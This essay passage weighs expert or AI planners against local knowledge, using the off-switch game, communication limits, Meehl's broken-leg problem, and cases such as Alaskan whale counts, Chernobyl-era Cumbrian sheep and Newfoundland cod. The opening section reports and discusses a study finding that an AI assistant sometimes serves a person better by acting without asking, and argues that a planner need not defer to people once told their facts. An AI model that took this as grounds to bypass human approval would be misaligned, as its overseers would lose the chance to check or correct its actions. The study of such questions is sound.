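The human in the original off-switch game knows everything that matters to the choice. Residents know about the gate, but not how high the water will be at the bridge by midnight. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) changes the game so that each side sees only part of the situation.

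In their main example a woman asks an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and the assistant doesn't. The assistant has obtained some code and knows whether it suits the old version or the new one. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
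|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, the woman decides using only her half of the information. On the old version, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On the new version, it is worth +2, so she agrees. The average value over all four cases is 1.

The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code. The woman still refuses when her computer has the old version and agrees when it has the new one. Old-version code does little harm on the wrong machine, so the assistant can safely run it without asking, and she now refuses only code that would crash the computer. Even though she is perfectly rational and the assistant has no aims but hers, it serves her best by sometimes not asking.

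Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can decide alone, even if neither knows the full situation. When each side knows something the other doesn't, giving either one more information never lowers the best average result they can reach, but it can make the assistant ask less often. In a variant of the game, the woman at first knows only roughly which version she has. When she learns it exactly, the best average rises from 1 to 4/3, and the assistant consults her in fewer cases. The two can now single out the worst case and run the code in all the others, but to do that, the assistant has to run one type of code without asking.

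If the assistant asks only about one type of code, the woman can also work out from being asked which type it is. People may miss such clues, and Garber and colleagues show that giving extra information to a human who ignores them can make the outcome worse. For their other results, they assume a rational human, shared aims, a single round and advice that uses no resources. They leave open how often real situations resemble their examples.

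Talking would help more than any pattern of asking and not asking. If the woman told the assistant which version she had, it would run the code only in the two good cases, for an average of 2. In general, when the human can pass on everything she has observed, the assistant no longer needs to defer to her. Residents can explain the mill gate in one sentence, and a planner that believes them and shares their aims can then redraw the route itself and doesn't need them to review the result. The case for deferring to residents is stronger when they cannot put what they know into words, or when the planner may not share their aims.

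### How much people would have to tell

People can easily tell a planner everything they know when it is a single fact about a gate. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, study a case where this is not easy. A planner has to divide different items among several people so that the items' total value to them is as high as possible, and each person knows only what the items are worth to them. Nisan and Segal assume that everyone is honest, set aside the computation required, and count how much people have to communicate.

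Items may be worth more or less together than apart, as a pump is worth nothing without a hose. A person may therefore have a separate value for every possible bundle, and thirty items make more than a billion bundles. With two people and forty items, the planner could give everything to whichever person values the full set more. To guarantee any improvement on that, the two people would have to send about 16 gigabytes of data, which Nisan and Segal calculate would take 164 years of continuous typing.

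More computing power does not reduce how much people must communicate, since the values are in their heads. Nisan and Segal think that communication is a greater limit than computation in practice. When they wrote, programs could already find the best division of hundreds of items once they had the values.

Checking a finished proposal does not always save people most of this effort. Nisan and Segal imagine an oracle that knows everybody's values, and so knows the best division, but has to prove it to an outsider who doesn't know them. The oracle makes an announcement, and each person accepts or rejects it based only on their own preferences. To prove that the division is best, the announcement must contain enough information to work out a set of prices at which nobody would prefer a different bundle. In the worst case, that means a price for every bundle, which is as much information as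 one person's complete preferences.

A plan is easier to check when there is less to divide. Segal (2006), in *Communication in Economic Mechanisms*, considers one object and two people, as with a single spare pump in the flood district. Households A and B each value the pump at 0, 1, 2 or 3, and only the household itself knows its value. The planner proposes to give the pump to B at a price of 1. B accepts if the pump is worth at least 1 to B, and A accepts if it is worth no more than 1 to A. If both accept, an outsider knows that B values the pump at least as highly as A does, although neither household has revealed its exact value. If A values the pump at 2, A rejects the proposal, and the planner has to try a higher price or offer the pump to A.

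Finding the right household from scratch is not much harder here. Reporting both values in full takes four yes-or-no answers (four bits). Two are enough if A first says whether its value is low (0 or 1) or high (2 or 3), and B then says who should have the pump. B takes it after "low" unless it is worth nothing to B, and after "high" only if it is worth 3 to B.

Segal extends the idea to choices that involve no money. Each person receives a list of alternatives and confirms that the proposal is at least as good for them as anything on the list. For example, a household might compare its proposed evacuation route with two others. This check suits goals that align with people's own preferences, such as the highest total value or a division in which nobody envies anyone else.

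Checking a plan by whether every household agrees to it fails for some kinds of fairness. Suppose the household that gets the pump is supposed to pay half of what it thinks the pump is worth to the other household, so that both gain equally. If B gets the pump and values it more than the planner thought, B should pay more than the plan proposes, but will accept the lower payment all the more gladly. Every household's agreement is therefore no evidence that the plan shares the benefits equally.

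The enormous numbers are worst cases, which assume that people could have any preferences. If the forty items were identical, an approximately best division would need very little communication, and if the items are substitutes for one another, a single price for each is enough. A planner that can predict most of what people want also has less to ask them. Nisan and Segal show that the average amount of communication can be enormous too, but only under some patterns of preferences, which they do not claim are realistic. For the flood district, this means only that people have to tell the planner whatever it cannot predict about their wishes, however fast it computes.

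Showing people a draft can shorten what they have to say, but it can also help them slant it in their own favor. Segal describes an example from his work with Ronald Fadel, in which a manager has a private goal and an expert has private knowledge about how to achieve different goals. If the expert has to share this knowledge without knowing the goal, the message is exponentially long. If the manager announces the goal first, the expert can give a short answer, but can also bend it to his own advantage. Similarly, a mill's owner who sees a draft plan doesn't have to describe his whole property, but he also learns exactly which objection would move the route off his land.

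### Real and imagined broken legs

Honest reviewers can also object too much. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a fact that should overrule a formula. A formula based on a professor's habits predicts that he will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg, and no sensible person who knew that would stick with the prediction. Like the locked gate, a broken leg is too rare for a formula to include, but anyone can verify it, and it all but settles the question.

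Meehl is nevertheless famous for evidence that favours statistical prediction over expert judgement. By 1954 about twenty studies had compared statistical predictions with the informal judgement of clinicians, and the statistical predictions were at least as accurate in every one. In a 1989 review, Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust wrote that this was partly because clinicians who are free to depart from a formula see too many exceptions, and so make more wrong corrections than right ones.

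When exceptions are rare, an observer can easily overrule a formula too often. Suppose 10 cases in 1,000 contain a real "broken leg", a decisive fact the formula leaves out. An observer who spots all ten but also imagines one in 5% of the other cases will overrule the formula about 60 times, with good reason in only ten of them.

Gordon Allport, another psychologist, had objected to the whole statistical approach. He argued in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from such a home has an 80% chance of reoffending. The delinquent either will or won't, Allport said, and somebody who knew all the causes at work in his life could predict which. Residents who say their street is different are making much the same argument. Allport was right that knowing the causes would allow a better prediction than the average, just as knowing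 about the gate gives the resident a better estimate than the planner's 0.7. But knowing only that a case has its own causes does not improve the prediction. A resident who feels the route is wrong for this street, without a particular fact in mind, may do no better than the average.

An objection that includes a decisive, checkable fact deserves far more attention than a general sense that the planner has missed something. The boatman's warning about the landing place includes no such fact, so the planner would have to judge it by the boatman's record.

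### Testing whether a judgement adds information

A reviewer adds information if combining their judgement with the planner's data predicts outcomes better than the data alone. Comparing how often the reviewer and the planner are right does not measure this. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) shows that an expert can be much less accurate than an algorithm and still have information that the algorithm could never derive from its data.

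In a simplified version of their example, the outcome is the sum of two numbers, X and U. The algorithm is given only X and predicts X. The expert sees both numbers but judges them crudely, counting each as +1 if positive and −1 if negative. When X is 10 and U is 1, the outcome is 11, the algorithm predicts 10 and the expert predicts 2. When X is 10 and U is −1, the outcome is 9, the algorithm again predicts 10 and the expert predicts 0. The expert's forecasts are far too low, but they correctly rank two cases for which the algorithm gives the same prediction.

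The test looks for this pattern. Its starting hypothesis is that the expert adds nothing, so that among cases with the same recorded data X, the expert's judgement Ŷ is unrelated to the outcome Y:

H₀: Y ⊥ Ŷ | X.

The tester pairs cases whose records match or nearly match, then decides by coin toss whether to swap the expert's two judgements in each pair. If the expert knows nothing beyond the records, the swapped judgements should do about as well as the real ones. The tester repeats the swapping many times and counts how often the swapped judgements do better. If they almost never do, the expert must be using something that is not in the records.

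Alur and colleagues applied this to 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with bleeding in the gut. Emergency doctors decided whether to admit each one. Hospitals also have a standard risk score for such patients, based on nine facts such as pulse and blood pressure. Patients counted as needing admission if they later needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died or had to come back within 30 days. By that measure, the doctors' decisions were right 55% of the time, while a rule of admitting everyone who scored above 1 was right 60% of the time. The rule caught 98% of the patients who needed admission, compared with 99% for the doctors.

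If a hospital used the rule alone because of those figures, it would probably lose useful information that the doctors had. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical records, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed errors in only two. If the doctors had known only the nine facts, a split like that would be about as likely as 42 heads in 44 coin tosses. They could have known, for example, whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which make bleeding worse. The score leaves this out, and the hospital's records may omit it too.

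This is strong evidence that the doctors had information beyond the nine recorded facts, but it does not measure how much that information was worth. The swap made no difference in the other 956 pairs, partly because the doctors admitted 86% of all patients and so usually made the same decision for both members of a pair. A planner who had the patients' full histories, rather than only those nine facts, might already know much of what the doctors knew.

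Testing residents against an AI planner would be harder. The method needs cases with matching records, and Alur and colleagues say that it works poorly when the records contain many variables. No two river districts would match on all the data a capable planner has. The tester could instead pair plans to which the planner gave the same chance of success, and Alur and colleagues allow for this by using the algorithm's prediction in place of the records. But a positive result could then mean either that the residents have facts the planner lacks or that the planner is reasoning badly about facts it already has. A planner that reasoned better would match the residents without new data only in the second case.

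Reviewers also change what they are judging. If the residents object to the footbridge and the council moves the route, nobody finds out whether the original plan would have failed. Alur and colleagues set aside cases in which the expert's judgement affects the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts their test to such cases, using an experiment in which college advisers decided which students to help and how. The adapted test checks whether the advisers' actions are related to students' later results after accounting for the college's administrative data. There must be such a relationship if advisers are picking the right help for the right student, but it does not prove that they are, since some kinds of help may benefit everybody.

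A later section describes experiments that compare villagers' judgements with household surveys. These avoid the problem because the judgements cannot change what the surveys measure. A council could run a similar test by asking residents to mark the weak points in the plan for the last flood before showing them the record of what went wrong. It would have to choose residents who had not seen those failures themselves, or it would be testing their memory.

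## Cases in which local people corrected expert predictions

A planner with a good general model of floods can still be wrong about one river. It may have used a soil absorption rate measured in another valley, or left out the drains, through which water can come up before the river tops its banks. It may rely on records from a gauge that stops working in the worst floods, or not know that the mill owners already agree among themselves when to open their sluices. Researchers have documented errors of each kind in cases where local people disagreed with experts and were at least partly right.

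People often cite these cases to argue for consulting residents. But the experts had patchy data and the methods of their time, and a much better reasoner might have avoided some of their errors with the same records.

### Whales under the Alaskan ice

In 1977 the International Whaling Commission imposed a moratorium on bowhead whale hunting by Alaska's indigenous communities. NOAA, the American agency that ran the count, had reported that fewer than 1,000 whales remained in the stock. Each spring, its observers stood on the ice near Barrow and counted the whales that swam past through leads, which are channels of open water in the sea ice. The scientists thought the migration stopped when the leads closed.

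The hunters thought the scientists were undercounting bowhead whales. North Slope Borough's *Bowhead Migration Under the Ice* quotes Harry Brower Sr., a senior Iñupiat whaling captain: "There are a lot of bowheads out there that the scientists aren't counting." He said many were out in the ice, where the observers could not see them. A bowhead can break through ice with the top of its skull to breathe, so it can keep travelling even when a lead (a channel of open water in the ice) closes.

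Researchers tested this by lowering microphones into the water. *Passive acoustic location of bowhead whales in a population census* reports 182 whale sounds located over 48 hours. Of these sounds, 68% came from more than 2 km away, but only 1% of the 242 whales that observers saw were that far out. More than half the sounds came from beyond 3 km, where observers saw no whales. The number of calls did not track the number of whales in sight, so the sounds could not be used to count whales, but they showed that much of the migration was passing out of view. Other whales turned up under the ice as far as 20 km from its edge. The commission agreed to correct for distant whales and closed leads, and the estimates roughly doubled, according to North Slope Borough.

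The hunters' objection explains only part of the original error. *Ice-Based Census of Bowhead Whales Migrating Past Point Barrow, Alaska, 1978-1983* estimated that 3,674 whales passed within view of the observers, after correcting for poor visibility and hours when nobody was watching. Those whales were not under distant ice, so most of the rise from "fewer than 1,000" came from more thorough counting. Adding the whales too far out to see, estimated from aerial surveys, raised the figure only to about 4,200. The larger correction came later, and *Estimates of Bowhead Whale (Balaena mysticetus) Numbers in the Beaufort Sea* cites a total of 7,800.

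The whale population was also growing. North Slope Borough's *Ice-Based Census* gives 10,470 whales in 2001, 16,892 in 2011, and growth of about 3.4% a year up to 2001. At that rate, there would have been about 4,700 whales in 1977, or between 3,200 and 7,000 given the margin of error in the growth rate. The estimate behind the moratorium was therefore too low by a factor of at least three, but far less than seventeen.

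A better analyst might have grown suspicious from the sightings alone. If whales stopped whenever a lead closed, a crowd of them should have come past when it reopened, and an analyst could have looked for one. But nobody could have worked out from the sightings how many whales passed out of sight. Brower could not supply that number either, so the scientists used microphones and aircraft to estimate it after he told them where to look.

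Brower and the other captains also wanted a bigger quota. Anyone who dismissed objections from interested parties would have dismissed this one.

### The wrong soil in Cumbria

In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of northern and western Britain. On 13 May, officials measured 1,500 becquerels per kilogram in lamb from the Cumbrian fells, above the limit of 1,000 (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second). On 20 June, the agriculture ministry banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and North Wales, and said the ban would last three weeks.

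Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, explains where the three-week prediction came from. A lamb loses half the caesium in its body about every 12 days, so a lamb at 1,500 becquerels that ate only clean grass would fall to about 450 after three weeks, well under the limit. The scientists expected the new grass to be clean because caesium in lowland soils sticks to clay, where roots cannot take it up. In the acid, peaty soil of the hills, caesium stayed available to plants, so the sheep kept eating it.

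The ministry made the ban indefinite in July. At their widest, the restrictions covered about 9,800 holdings and more than four million sheep, according to the Food Standards Agency's *Post-Chernobyl monitoring and controls survey reports*. The Independent reported that the last restrictions, on 334 farms in North Wales and eight in Cumbria, ended on 1 June 2012. The agency lifted them after calculating the dose that a heavy eater of lamb would receive and finding the risk very low. The restrictions therefore lasted 26 years partly because officials kept to a fixed limit.

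The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers, but his paper *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) does not record them forecasting that the contamination would last for years. That forecast appears in popular versions of the story, such as Waldman's *The Physicist and the Shepherd*, which says that the physicists predicted three weeks while the farmers, who knew no nuclear physics, predicted years. According to Wynne, the scientists' mistake became apparent over the following two years, as contamination stayed high and people looked for the reason. Some ecologists told Wynne's team that they had known all along and had warned the government, which ignored them. Sanchez, Wright and colleagues, in *High plant uptake of radiocesium from organic soils* (1999), likewise write that the soil properties responsible "have been known for some time", although nobody had quantified them.

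A better planner could probably have avoided the most famous error in this case without asking any farmers. It needed a soil map and a careful reading of the research, and it should at least have noticed that its figures came from clay. It might still have got the duration wrong. edie's *Chernobyl fall-out will affect Europe for far longer than expected* reports that scientists later had to lengthen their estimates again. In the first years after the accident, contamination in plants, water and young fish halved every one to four years, but it later took six to thirty years to halve.

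### What the farmers did know

The farmers corrected the ministry's advice about sheep. Officials told them to keep their lambs a little longer on the valley pastures, which were cleaner than the fell tops. But hill farms have very little valley grass, and one farmer told Wynne that it would be "reduced to a desert in days". The lambs would also eat what the breeding ewes needed, which would harm the next year's lambing. Some farmers followed the advice anyway and lost their compensation because they had not sold within the set period. Another official expected caesium levels to fall once the sheep were on bought-in feed, and mentioned straw, but the farmer who recalled this had never heard of sheep eating it.

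Better radiation science would not have helped with this. A planner that had read widely about hill farming might have known that valley grass is scarce and what sheep will eat, but not how much grass each farm had left that August or which farmers would run out of cash if they waited. Contamination also varied between farms in the same valley and even within one farm, so the farmers' knowledge of where their flocks grazed was useful.

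The ministry's scientists also tried spreading bentonite, a clay that binds caesium, on hillside plots. They fenced sheep in on the treated plots and compared them with sheep on untreated ones. The farmers warned that sheep accustomed to roaming the open fell would lose condition behind a fence and ruin the experiment. Wynne writes that the scientists ignored the warning, then quietly abandoned the trials for the reasons the farmers had given.

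*Thirty years after the Chernobyl accident* (Beresford, Fesenko and colleagues, 2016), co-written by one of the scientists who worked on bentonite, gives a different account. It reports that bentonite did reduce the caesium in the meat, but that the adult sheep ate less and lost weight. Repeatedly spreading clay over so much rugged land was also impractical. The paper links the lost appetite to the bentonite, noting that reindeer also eat less when given a lot of it in their feed, and does not mention the fences. If this explanation is right, the farmers correctly predicted thin sheep but for the wrong reason, much as Polanyi's subjects expected the electric shock at the right moment and then named the wrong syllable. Neither account gives the weights of the sheep on the untreated plots, which would settle the question because a fence would have made those sheep thinner too.

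### River fish in Brooklyn

In the 1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency set out to estimate how much toxic material people in Greenpoint/Williamsburg, Brooklyn, took in from air, water and food combined. The district was poor and heavily industrial, with about 160,000 residents. For food, the agency assumed a standard urban diet.

At public meetings, residents said that this left out the fish from the East River that many local people were living on. *Combining community-based research and local knowledge to confront asthma and subsistence-fishing hazards* (Corburn, 2002) reports that the agency had never heard of this and that the residents had only anecdotes. Many of the anglers were immigrants who spoke little English and were unlikely to talk to officials. So a neighbourhood group, The Watchperson Project, adapted the agency's questionnaires and sent volunteers to two piers, where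 they interviewed more than 200 anglers. The average angler caught 57 fish a week, and each member of an angler's family ate nine to ten.

The agency then tested fish from the river. Its reference dose for dioxins was a billionth of a milligram per kilogram of body weight a day. It estimated that an adult who ate a lot of the fish took in 82 times that dose, and a child 150 times. At average contamination levels, the estimated lifetime risk of cancer was about 1 in 24 for the heaviest eaters and 1 in 170 for the lightest. Even the lower estimate is thousands of times the agency's usual standard of one in a million. The agency's method uses deliberately cautious assumptions, such as that even the smallest dose carries some risk, so the true figures may be a good deal lower.

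The expert model left out exposure from eating fish caught in the river. Planners might have inferred part of this, since New York State had already tested the fish and issued warnings about eating them, which suggested that some people did. They could also have estimated the amount eaten, because it turned out to match the agency's own data from other places where people live on the fish they catch. But the agency did not know that people in this neighbourhood lived that way.

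The residents could not have found the danger alone, though. The anglers knew what they ate but had no way to test it for dioxin, and the laboratory's measurements didn't show who was eating the fish. Gogoll describes this kind of problem in software companies, where nobody can see the harm until someone combines what two people know.

Corburn's *Environmental Justice, Local Knowledge, and Risk* describes how residents also told the agency that hundreds of families lived above dry cleaners, small sources of solvent fumes that its assessments generally left out. The Watchperson group also matched a city register of polluting premises to a map of the neighbourhood's 15,167 plots. The federal register listed fewer than 50 polluters there, whereas the city's had 3,869 records, including boilers, small incinerators and paint shops. The agency could add only some of these sources because its air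 model lost accuracy at such a fine scale. The register is a weaker argument for local reviewers than the fish example, because a more diligent planner could have requested it from the city.

### Two ways of fishing for cod

From 1977, the Canadian government managed the cod off northern Newfoundland and expected the stock to grow. Its scientists estimated the number of fish from research surveys and from offshore trawlers' catch per hour of fishing. As the stock shrank, the trawlers' catch rates held up because skippers could still find the dense groups that remained and their equipment kept improving.

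Inshore fishers set traps and nets near the coast and wait for the cod to arrive. During the 1980s many of them complained that fewer and smaller fish were coming in. In 1989 the government's scientists sharply lowered their estimate of the stock. The government closed the fishery in July 1992.

Barbara Neis, a sociologist at Memorial University of Newfoundland, and her colleagues later interviewed fishers about their careers for *Fisheries assessment* (1999). The researchers could quantify four changes in how people fished, all of which had made fishing more efficient over the decades before 1992, while the catch for a given amount of fishing effort fell. Together, these trends imply a steeper decline in fish than either would alone. If better gear doubles what a boat can catch from the same water, but the boat catches 30% less, the density of fish has dropped by 65%.

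A more capable model would have caught much of this error. Fisheries scientists already knew that catch rates can stay high while a stock declines, and the department could compare catch rates with its own surveys. The department knew less about how much the boats had improved, which fishers could have told it. An earlier paper from the same project, *Northern Cod Stock Assessment*, lists such changes and the structure of the stock among four subjects on which fishers could help.

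The inshore fishers competed with the trawlers for the same cod, so they had a motive to say that offshore fishing was harmful. Their complaints might have changed little even if everyone had believed them. An official review in 1990 blamed weak science, but Chisholm argues in a Memorial University thesis that politicians also deliberately misread the assessments to justify a larger fishing industry. For 1989, the scientists advised cutting the permitted catch from 266,000 tonnes to 125,000, but the government allowed 235,000.

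### Water temples in Bali

In the 1970s, Indonesian officials urged Balinese rice farmers to plant new, fast-growing varieties as often as they could. The anthropologist J. Stephen Lansing described the results in *Priests and Programmers* (1991). Farmers had long agreed on their planting dates at water temples, which the officials took to be purely religious. Once farmers stopped following a common calendar, water ran short and pests multiplied, because some nearby field always had a crop for them to eat. Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer later simulated 172 farmers' associations along two rivers. Harvests were best when the associations coordinated on about the same scale as the temples did.

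The officials failed to account for a system of coordination that already existed. A planner that reasoned well could have worked out that farmers needed some coordination, since neighbours who all plant together starve the pests but all need water at once. It could not have deduced that the temples were providing it. Not every farmer would necessarily have pointed this out, because a farmer can follow the temple's calendar without knowing what it does for the whole valley. The replies could have missed the problem if a planner had sent each household only the lines of the plan about its own fields, though that approach might work well for the mill gate.

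### Harm that people cannot notice

From the 1970s the government of Bangladesh, UNICEF and other organisations encouraged villagers to drink from tube wells, which are narrow pipes sunk into the ground, instead of from ponds and rivers full of germs. The wells were popular, and villagers paid for many of them. But much of the groundwater contained natural arsenic, which has no taste, smell or colour in water, and the first marks on the skin often take years to appear. In 2001 the British Geological Survey and the Bangladeshi government published a national survey in which 27% of the shallow wells tested exceeded the country's limit of 50 micrograms of arsenic per litre.

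Millions of villagers could have reviewed the well programme in advance, but probably hardly any would have objected because of arsenic. In their experience, the water was clear and better than pond water. The experts missed the arsenic too, because for years they did not test for it. Chemical tests revealed the error, and either a planner or a village could have bought one.

The Chernobyl accident produced a similar case much closer to the reactor. Beresford and colleagues report that officials in some contaminated areas banned people from eating forest mushrooms and berries, which can concentrate caesium, and that people often ignored the bans. In one Russian village, mushrooms and berries supplied 6% of the caesium in people's diet in 1987 and 25% in 1996. The share rose partly because farm food had become less contaminated, but there are also reports that people were eating more from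 the forest. Families who had gathered there for generations knew where the best mushrooms grew, but they couldn't tell from this which ones were radioactive. In one Belarusian village, researchers helped residents gain practical knowledge of radiation. The contamination in their milk fell, and they could sell it to the regional dairy again.

People learn from local experience to expect a harm when they can notice it soon enough to connect it with its cause, as they easily can with a locked gate. But residents of the flood district would be poor judges of whether floodwater might spread solvents from an old factory, unless one of them remembered what the factory used.

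### Confident and wrong

Local people also sometimes believe things that are false. Many of the Cumbrian farmers thought the caesium on their land had come from Sellafield, the nuclear site on the coast below them, and not from Chernobyl at all. They had reasons to think so, since the longest-lasting restrictions formed a crescent almost centred on Sellafield, and a reactor there had caught fire in 1957, after which the authorities had kept a great deal secret. One farmer had also noticed that steam from the site's cooling towers drifted into the fells just where the contamination was worst.

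The scientists were equally sure that the caesium had not come from Sellafield. Fallout from Chernobyl had about two parts of caesium-137 to one of caesium-134, whereas older material from Sellafield had about ten to one, and the samples seemed to match Chernobyl. Wynne reports that officials later admitted that only about half of the caesium was from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. Both sides had been too confident. One farmer was perhaps nearest to the truth when he said he thought that fallout had been building up ever since the plant opened and that "Chernobyl has gone on top of it".

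New England fishermen made a clearer mistake about cod, the same species that had vanished from Newfoundland. For years they insisted that federal surveys greatly underestimated the cod in the Gulf of Maine, because they were still finding plenty. In response, Massachusetts ran its own survey from a commercial fishing boat. The Boston Globe reported in 2017 that the state's scientists agreed with federal scientists that cod were at a historic low, down about 80% in a decade. The fishermen were probably reporting their catches honestly, but they fish where the cod are, and the last places to hold cod can look as full as ever. The same bias had misled the Canadian government when it relied on catch rates from trawlers.

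Inshore fishers in Newfoundland avoided this error because their traps, like a survey, stay in one place. Calling both groups "local people" hides the difference in how they got their evidence. A planner who receives an objection from a fisher, or from a resident who says a street never floods, can ask where that person made their observations and what they would have seen if they were wrong.

### Why famous cases cannot show how often locals are right

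Wynne's farmers, Brower and the Brooklyn anglers are famous because events supported them, at least in part. Cases in which residents were mistaken, such as a village that wrongly complained about a dam, rarely become the subject of well-known papers. The number of good stories is therefore almost no evidence of how often local people are right. If residents were right in 5% of 10,000 disputes with planners, a sociologist would have 500 cases to choose from, and if they were right in half, there would be 5,000. Five equally impressive examples would be easy to find either way.

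Many disputes also end without anybody finding out who was right. FiskerForum's *Fisheries philosopher studying cod* describes a Newfoundland fisher named Hedderson who thought there was enough cod for a small trap fishery. Government scientists disagreed, though both sides thought the stock was growing. If officials prevent the fishing, nobody learns whether the stock could have supported it. A collection of disputes leaves out errors that nobody disputed, such as the arsenic, even though they count against the claim that local review catches what experts miss.

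Researchers also often arrive after the event. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a review in Times Higher Education, describes a book of such studies, apparently modelled on Wynne's, whose researchers interviewed local people after a problem had arisen. By then everybody knows the experts were wrong, and people may remember their doubts as firmer or earlier than they were. Neis and her colleagues guarded against this by cross-checking what fishers told them. The cod dispute was also documented earlier than most. *The Social Construction and Reconstruction of a Scientific Crisis* (Finlayson 1991) analysed the government's assessments the year before the fishery closed, though after government scientists had lowered their estimate.

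People cite the famous cases in new disputes. FFAW, the Newfoundland fishers' union, recently compared heavy offshore fishing of another cod stock to the years before the collapse, and quoted a fisher who said inshore harvesters had long thought its size was overestimated. They may be right, but the fishers' earlier success is weak evidence of that unless somebody also counts the warnings that proved wrong.

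Such a count would have to begin before the outcome was known. In Cumbria, someone could have written down every objection the farmers made in June 1986, including the ones about Sellafield, and scored them all ten years later. Wynne's paper is no substitute for that list, because he was studying why farmers distrusted scientists and chose his quotations for that purpose. The cases show that particular local facts sometimes make a plan fail and that affected people sometimes know them. They don't justify changing the invented figure of 50% used earlier for the share of a plan's errors that such facts cause.

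## Experiments comparing local judgement with central data

Economists have run experiments in which they ask people to judge their neighbours or their staff, then compare the answers with a separate measurement. They record every answer, so nobody can select only the cases where local people were right. The questions include who is poor, whose business would grow with a little money, and whose work would improve under closer supervision. Answering these questions is different from finding a fault in a plan, but the experiments do test whether local people know things that a planner's data leave out.

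### Picking the businesses that would grow

In *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022) asked 1,345 owners of very small businesses in Amravati, Maharashtra, India, to predict which of them would gain most from a US$100 grant. Typical owners were tailors, hairdressers and grocers who made about $2.50 a day. The researchers sorted them into groups of about five close neighbours, who visited each other 22 times a month on average. Each owner sat behind a privacy screen and rated everyone in the group by how much the grant would raise that person's profits. A lottery then awarded the grant to about a third of the owners.

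The researchers awarded the grants by lottery because nobody can observe what a particular owner would have earned without one. Among highly rated owners, the difference in later earnings between lottery winners and losers measures the grant's effect. The same comparison measures its effect on poorly rated owners.

Across all the owners, winning a grant raised monthly household income by 9.4% of the grant's value. For the third whom their peers rated highest, the increase was between 24% and 30%, depending on whether it was measured in profits or total income. For the other two-thirds, the researchers could not distinguish the effect from zero. Highly rated winners also put more into stock and equipment and worked almost ten more hours a week.

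These figures are rough because small traders' earnings vary widely. The average rise in household income was about 570 rupees a month, give or take 800. The owners also reported their own earnings, and some may have exaggerated to both their neighbours and the surveyors, which would make the neighbours' ratings look more accurate than they were. Hussam and colleagues reply that the ratings still predicted who would gain after they adjusted for each owner's income and profits before the grant, which should remove much of the effect of exaggeration.

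### What the peers' ratings added

A lender could also look for promising owners using recorded traits, such as education, past profits, days worked and memory test scores. The paper originally reported that these traits were about as informative as peers' ratings, and better at predicting gains in profits. They appeared much weaker at predicting gains in income. The third of owners with the most promising traits gained 13.6% a month, compared with 38% when the researchers combined traits with peers' ratings. J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, gives the same comparison in its summary, *Impact of Community Information in Identifying High Ability Microentrepreneurs*.

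That comparison was wrong. Masetto and Ubfal (2023), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, re-ran the code and found that it listed some variables in the wrong order, so that predictions of profits had stood in for predictions of income. Hussam and colleagues published a correction in August 2023. The corrected estimates imply these monthly returns for the top third:

| How the lender picks the top third | Extra profits, as a share of the grant | Extra income, as a share of the grant |
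|---|---|---|
| Peers' ratings alone | 24% | 30% |
| Recorded traits alone | 26% | 40% |
| Both together | 38% | 47% |

A lender who can use only one source should therefore use the traits. The peers' ratings still add about 12 percentage points to the return in profits, but only about six to the return in income, a gain that could be due to chance.

The table does not show that a lender has to hand out grants at random and wait for the results, as the researchers did, to learn which traits predict growth. The peers could make their predictions without such a trial.

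Masetto and Ubfal reproduced the paper's other results. The main finding held when they treated extreme values differently and when they divided the owners into quarters instead of thirds. The gap between top-rated and middle-rated owners was clear for men but not for women, who made up about 40% of the sample. Because they reanalysed the same data, their work does not show whether traders in another town would judge each other as well.

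Awadey, Boudreau and Davies (2026), in *Embedding peer interactions in business support programmes to generate information*, are running a trial in Ghana with owners of slightly larger firms, few of whom knew each other beforehand. After four days of group training and a later round of 20-minute conversations, 333 owners could rank each other's education, business size and profits fairly well. Whether they can also predict growth is not yet known, because the follow-up surveys are not finished. Awadey and colleagues note that attempts to predict growth from programme records have largely failed, even with machine learning.

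In India, several peers' ratings together predicted profits better than one peer's rating. A one-point difference in the average of four peers' ratings went with an extra 673 rupees of monthly profit from the grant, compared with 91 rupees for a single peer's rating. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of averaging, because averages vary less than single ratings, so one point is a bigger gap between averages. Still, people's errors partly cancel when several judge the same thing. Distributed review of a flood plan would often lack this benefit, since only one household may know about a particular drain.

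### Ratings that decide who gets the money

The owners in Amravati predicted each other's growth before anyone told them that ratings might affect the lottery. The figure of 24–30% for returns is therefore based on ratings that people had little reason to distort.

Hussam and colleagues tested whether people rank members of their group less accurately when the rankings affect who gets a reward. They told half the groups that the members whom their peers ranked highest would receive extra lottery tickets, and told the other half that the answers were only for research. Everyone then ranked the members of their group on income, profits or assets. When tickets were at stake, the correlation between the rankings and the truth was 30–34% lower on average. People had favoured themselves, their relatives and their close friends.

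The researchers also offered half the groups money for telling the truth. The payment averaged 100 rupees, about two-thirds of a day's wage, and depended on how each person's answers compared with those of the others (a later section explains such schemes). J-PAL reports that where tickets were at stake, the payments more than doubled the accuracy of what people said about each other. They did little for the accuracy of what people said about themselves. Letting neighbours see the answers improved accuracy when nothing was at stake, but had no clear effect when tickets were.

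Rigol and Roth (2017), in *Paying for the Truth*, found much the same among farmers whose reports would determine cash prizes. The farmers lied to help family and friends when they weren't paid, but paying them improved their reports.

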